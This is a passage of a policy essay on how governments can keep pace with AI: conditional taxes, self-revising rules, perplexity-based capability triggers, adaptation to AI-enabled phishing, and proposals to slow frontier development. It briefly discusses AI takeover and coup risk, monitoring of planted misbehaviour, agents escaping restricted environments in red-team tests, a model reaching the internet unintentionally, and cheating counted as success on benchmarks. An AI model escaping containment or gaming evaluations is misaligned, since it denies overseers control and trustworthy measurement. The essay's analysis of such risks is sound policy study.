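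A second objection is that these are ordinary policy problems. Countries have changed their taxes before, and courts have handled new products for centuries. Long's advice not to redesign taxes around a prediction fits this view. The objection is right that ordinary policy tools can work, at least for taxes and most liability, though there may be no such tool for questions about AI's moral status. It is less convincing about whether governments will act in time. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, lists major innovations in public finance, from the welfare state in the late 19th century to value added taxes in the late 20th, and notes that governments sometimes made them belatedly.

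Governments can pass rules now that take effect only under stated conditions, so they can prepare without betting on a forecast. In the invented country, parliament could decide now that the tax on capital will rise from 15% to 18% if labour's share of income falls to 50%. The higher rate never applies if Long is right, and if she is wrong, the government doesn't have to start a political fight in the middle of a crisis. The rule would need a measure of labour's share that is published promptly and that companies can't easily manipulate. A later parliament could also repeal the rule, especially if AI companies had become richer in the meantime.

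The third objection is that work on these problems draws effort away from making AI safe. If AI systems take control from people, it will hardly matter how well a country has designed its taxes. Forethought itself says that the risk of an AI takeover deserves much more attention than it gets. But an economist who studies taxation can't easily switch to testing AI models for deception, so more research on taxes doesn't necessarily mean less research on safety. Legislators' time is scarcer, though, and a committee that spends the spring on a wealth fund may have no time left for a bill on testing models. Voters are also more likely to ask legislators about jobs than about model testing.

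Some work serves both purposes. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who used AI to seize power would also make it easier for a misaligned AI system to do the same, because they would have to trust the AI with the takeover and couldn't easily ask other people to check what it was doing. Preventing such coups would therefore also reduce the risk of losing control to AI. In other cases the aims conflict. Putting all development of advanced AI into one project could reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would give whoever ran the project enormous power. A government that looked only at safety might choose the single project and overlook how much power it would concentrate.

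## Ways to shorten the delay besides better information

Lawmakers can make some difficult decisions before they become urgent by writing rules that adjust automatically as conditions change. For example, a tax rate could rise when labour's share of income falls, and some AI rules could work the same way. Governments can also use AI to speed up their own work, help people limit the damage from AI while lawmakers catch up, or try to slow AI development. All of these approaches need information, though often not the kind that general reports on AI provide.

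### Rules that revise themselves

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, who study technology governance, argue in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* that governments can regulate AI early, even if imperfectly, and correct the rules later. They write that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities feared passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the far greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. Regulators may make similar mistakes about AI. But the two also note that rules tend to persist even when new evidence suggests they should change, because agreement is hard to reach and institutions favour stability.

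Lawmakers can build revision into a rule in several ways, which differ most in what happens if everyone neglects the subject.

| Device | How it works | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Review date | Officials must reconsider the rule by a set date | The rule stays as it is |
| Expiry clause | The rule ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it | The rule ends |
| Delegated power | An agency may change the details without a new law | The details stay as they are |
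| Supervised trial | A company tests a product under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed | The trial ends and the usual rules apply |
| Capability trigger | A duty begins when a model reaches a measured level of ability | The duty begins anyway, provided somebody measures |

An expiry clause forces legislators to return to a subject, but they may not improve the rule when they do. When Congress returned to the American computer-fraud law after ten years, it made the law much broader. Expiry clauses also take up legislators' time and leave companies unsure whether to invest in complying. The right period is hard to choose for AI. Opponents of Obernolte and Trahan's draft freeze on state AI laws thought even three years was far too long.

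Delegated powers avoid the many votes that a new law needs, but they give unelected officials more control. Officials may still delay using these powers, as the European Commission has with the AI Act's compute threshold. A deadline could help, such as a duty to update the threshold every six months or publish reasons for leaving it unchanged.

Supervised trials give regulators direct information about a product in use before they write a general rule. But the trials take up skilled staff, and the companies that volunteer may be more careful than the rest.

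### A capability trigger, from measurement to duty

Capability triggers already exist inside AI companies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. But OpenAI judges whether its own models have reached them. A rule for the whole industry would need a measurement that regulators and competitors also accept.

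In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that leading companies agree not to take models past a certain perplexity score until they could monitor them well enough, according to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI called perplexity, used alongside other tests, the most promising basis for such thresholds.

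A tester calculates perplexity by showing the model a text one token at a time and recording the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If that probability is always one in four, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is 1 divided by their geometric mean. The lowest possible score is 1, for a perfect predictor. Yet Under30CEO reports that OpenAI published figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the latest models. These must be on another scale, perhaps the logarithm of perplexity, and a law would have to specify which scale it uses.

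Pachocki didn't name a first threshold, so suppose a law sets it at 0.75 on OpenAI's scale. The law might work like this:

1. A regulator keeps a secret collection of recent text.
2. Developers regularly test their models on it during training.
3. A developer whose model scores below 0.75 must stop training it.
4. Training may resume once the developer shows that its monitoring catches at least 95 of 100 planted attempts at misbehaviour.

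If everyone trusts the score, nobody has to hold a hearing or a vote before the duty begins. But suppose the company's test gives 0.76 and the regulator's gives 0.74. The company says its model saw some of the regulator's text during training, which made that text easier to predict. The regulator replies that the company chose unusually difficult text for its test. Scores fell by at least 0.11 in the 44 months between GPT-4's release and Pachocki's proposal. At that average rate, a difference of 0.02 represents up to about eight months of progress.

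If the law suspends the duty during the dispute, the company can finish training before anybody rules on it, but if the duty applies immediately, a faulty test could stop a harmless project for months. Lawmakers would have to decide in advance who bears the risk of a wrong measurement. They could also reduce the consequences of a small difference in scores. For example, a developer whose model scored between 0.73 and 0.77 might be allowed to continue, but only with outside evaluators present.

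Even an undisputed score might not reflect how dangerous a model is. Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't directly measure performance on the tasks people care about, and that reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. Other measures have problems too. For example, a duty triggered by a time horizon of 100 hours would have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol if METR had counted cheating as success, but not under either of METR's other scoring rules.

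Triggers can therefore speed up decisions, but they make the law more dependent on good measurement, because an automatic rule cannot make allowances for a dubious test result as an official deciding case by case can.

### Government's own use of AI

Public bodies could also keep up better by using AI themselves. A regulator may need AI tools to check AI companies' reports, supervise large numbers of AI agents and find security flaws before attackers do. If companies adopt such tools and their regulator doesn't, the regulator will understand less and less of what it oversees.

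The American government seems to use AI less than business does, although the figures are old and don't show how much work AI does in an agency. As of early 2025, private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to be related to AI, and the gap was widening. In surveys, public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies, which do most of the regulating, had few. But the number of AI uses that civilian agencies disclosed more than doubled between 2023 and 2024.

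Agencies adopt AI slowly for many of the reasons they adopted earlier technology slowly. They have old computer systems, complicated purchasing rules and too few technical staff. An official who tries a new tool also gets little reward if it works and may get the blame if it fails.

AI would mostly help with noticing problems and carrying out decisions. Suppose the 40 people in the EU's AI safety unit spend half their time reading companies' documents, and AI lets them read four times as fast. Each case would then take 62.5% as long, so the unit could handle 1.6 times as many cases, the same as 64 people working without AI. That is a large gain for a small agency, though the staff would still have to judge what the documents mean.

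The gain would have been smaller after the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. Software could have flagged OpenAI's unread email within minutes, but that would have shortened the wait for the government to accept the review by only about 1%.

Adopting AI hastily can be dangerous, as the earlier false accusations of welfare fraud suggest. If a benefits office checks a million honest claims with software that wrongly flags 1% of them, it will accuse 10,000 innocent people. A regulator that relies on an AI company's model to examine that same company would also have a conflict of interest. And if the American government adopts AI rapidly, rival countries might see that as a threat and speed up their own adoption.

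Slow adoption now could make rushed adoption more likely later, because a crisis might push government agencies to install AI before they have anyone who can test it. Hiring technical staff, modernising data systems and letting one agency rely on another's security approval would make adoption both faster and safer. Governments could also prepare teams of specialists to send to agencies in an emergency.

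Before an agency uses a tool, it needs to know how often the tool makes mistakes on the agency's own cases, which a general benchmark doesn't measure. The benefits office could run the software on old claims for which it already knows the right answers, a small burden compared with 10,000 false accusations.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Institutions can also limit the damage AI does before new rules take effect. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI policy addresses the first two stages. Society can adapt at the other three by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm, or remedying its wider effects.

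Their example is a criminal who has an AI model write spear-phishing messages, which are deceptive emails tailored to particular people. The criminal wants to break into an arms manufacturer's computers and sell the information on them to a foreign government.

| Stage | What happens | What the company or government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | The criminal uses AI to write messages to employees | The company makes employees' names and contact details harder to find |
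| Defend | An employee is fooled, and the criminal gets in | The company trains staff, installs tools that flag suspicious emails, and lets few people open sensitive files, only with a colleague's approval |
| Remedy | The foreign government copies the weapon or learns its weaknesses | The company keeps misleading documents among the real ones, and the government makes it less attractive for weapons experts to work abroad |

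Punishment also belongs under avoidance, even though it comes after the crime, because the prospect of it discourages people from trying.

The effects of these measures multiply. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year against a company, 10% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $100 million. If the three kinds of measure each halve one of these numbers, the total falls to $12.5 million. But if AI also lets criminals make ten times as many attempts, the total rises to $125 million, and the company is slightly worse off than at the start even though it adapted well.

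Adaptation has become more important because AI capabilities get harder to restrict as they become cheaper. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Restrictions also block useful work. A model that refuses to discuss viruses may hinder a terrorist, but it will also hinder a student or a scientist looking for a treatment.

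Many organisations can adapt without waiting for a legislature or for AI companies to agree. But potential victims often have to pay for it themselves, and a small hospital may be unable to afford what an arms manufacturer can. There is good evidence that adaptation can work for older technologies. For example, speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths in Britain. Bernardi and colleagues don't claim to show that their suggestions for AI would work as well.

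Two recent American measures fit the framework. *AI #196*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, reports that the country had a national policy on nucleic acid screening by late November 2026. Such screening, which includes checking orders for synthetic DNA, is a form of avoidance because it keeps materials from people who might misuse them. *AI #197* reports that in early December, after recent advances in cryptography, eight technology companies and the government urged a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. This is a form of defence, and a much larger task because thousands of organisations have to replace their own software.

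To adapt, people need to know which harm to prepare for. Training employees to spot phishing emails won't help much against a phone call that imitates their manager's voice. Companies can adjust such training sooner if they quickly report new attacks to each other.

### Proposals to slow AI development

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mainly wanted to strengthen policy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He called for compulsory tests of the most dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

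The next month he joined a request for tools to slow the technology. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (the frontier is the most capable models at a given time). It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and it had 1,324 signatures by early August, by Willison's count. Fortune (2026) explains that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary and did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

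Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate on it. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

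In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei turned these ideas into principles for legislation, which Lotz (2026) lists in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside tests and audits, and give evaluators access like an employee's. The government could block models whose safety had not kept pace with their capabilities. After training a significantly better model, a company would also have to wait before using it to help develop future ones. Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days and letting an agency extend the period, which would be a delegated power.

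The waiting period addresses the possibility that AI improves itself faster and faster. If each model helps build the next, a pause between them slows the whole sequence. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), both from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimate how much time various measures would gain.

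| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one company's initial training of a model by six weeks | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day waiting period for each new model | 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research |
| A 60–90 day waiting period for each new model | 2 months before AI fully automates AI research |
| Limiting research on better capabilities to 15% of computing power | 1 year before an "intelligence explosion", meaning extremely rapid AI progress |

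Delaying one training run gains little because researchers keep developing better methods in the meantime. Lifland stresses that the estimates for waiting periods are very uncertain, and all the figures depend on AI greatly accelerating its own development.

Two months is short compared with the time lawmakers have spent on the AI Act or the FRONTIER Act. Slowing AI by two months would help an agency that was about to finish a set of tests, but would make little difference to a legislature that hadn't started drafting.

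The limit on computing power would gain more time. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts the share of its computing power used to improve capabilities from 64% to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. Customers could then use existing models more, which would partly make up for getting better models later.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done

A short pause in training can be useful if a company knows what to do with it. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after one of them gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and the agents found flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI fixed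 these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the delay gave the company time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft, and that no incident prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period.

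Both companies kept releasing products. Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November, and OpenAI had released new models by the end of that month.

### Competition, lost benefits and enforcement

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the employees who signed the July letter acknowledged that no company can realistically slow down alone. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week pause is a substantial sacrifice. The pauses show that companies can tolerate a delay of a few weeks, but they are poor evidence that a company would accept a delay of a year.

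A rule for all American companies would solve that problem but leave competition with China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind. If China continued at full speed, a one-year American slowdown would seem to put it several months ahead. But Chinese companies progress partly by following American ones, such as by training on the outputs of American models and copying proven methods. Without this help, ChinaTalk estimates, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. It concludes that limits on American research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, and that holding back releases might not shrink it at all.

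Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long a slowdown needs to be. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. Anyone who expects researchers to solve the main safety problems within a year has much less reason to depend on such an agreement.

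Slowing AI also delays its benefits. If a better model would lead to a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year, getting the model two months later could mean about 1,700 more deaths. The loss is smaller where something else is already delaying the benefits, as in companies that haven't reorganised their work around the models they already have. A fair comparison would weigh these losses against the harm that the extra time prevents, but nobody can estimate that harm well.

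Enforcement is the weakest part of the voluntary measures. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, so outsiders can't check that the company moved it. The post still accepts that something moved, because Anthropic also mentioned a delay in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day rule is harder to check because it exempts research on safety and security, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

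Companies also can't see what their rivals are doing. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Larsen and Dean want companies to disclose how they use their computing power and have an independent auditor verify it. Evaluators inside the companies could do some of the same checking, and by December OpenAI had announced that it would allow at least some. So a slowdown needs detailed information about companies' conduct, much of which governments can't currently demand.

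### The position in December 2026

As of 4 December, the White House accord was still voluntary, and Trump continued to resist measures that might hold the industry back, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). No federal law required an AI company to slow down. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on the most capable models, with some Republican support, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

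Even with those majorities, the Democrats would need Republican votes. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so up to four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, which would require up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

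States may act sooner, because Democrats also won full control of six more state governments. Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum standards and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points. If Congress blocks state rules without passing strong ones of its own, it will remove the quickest way to get a binding limit.
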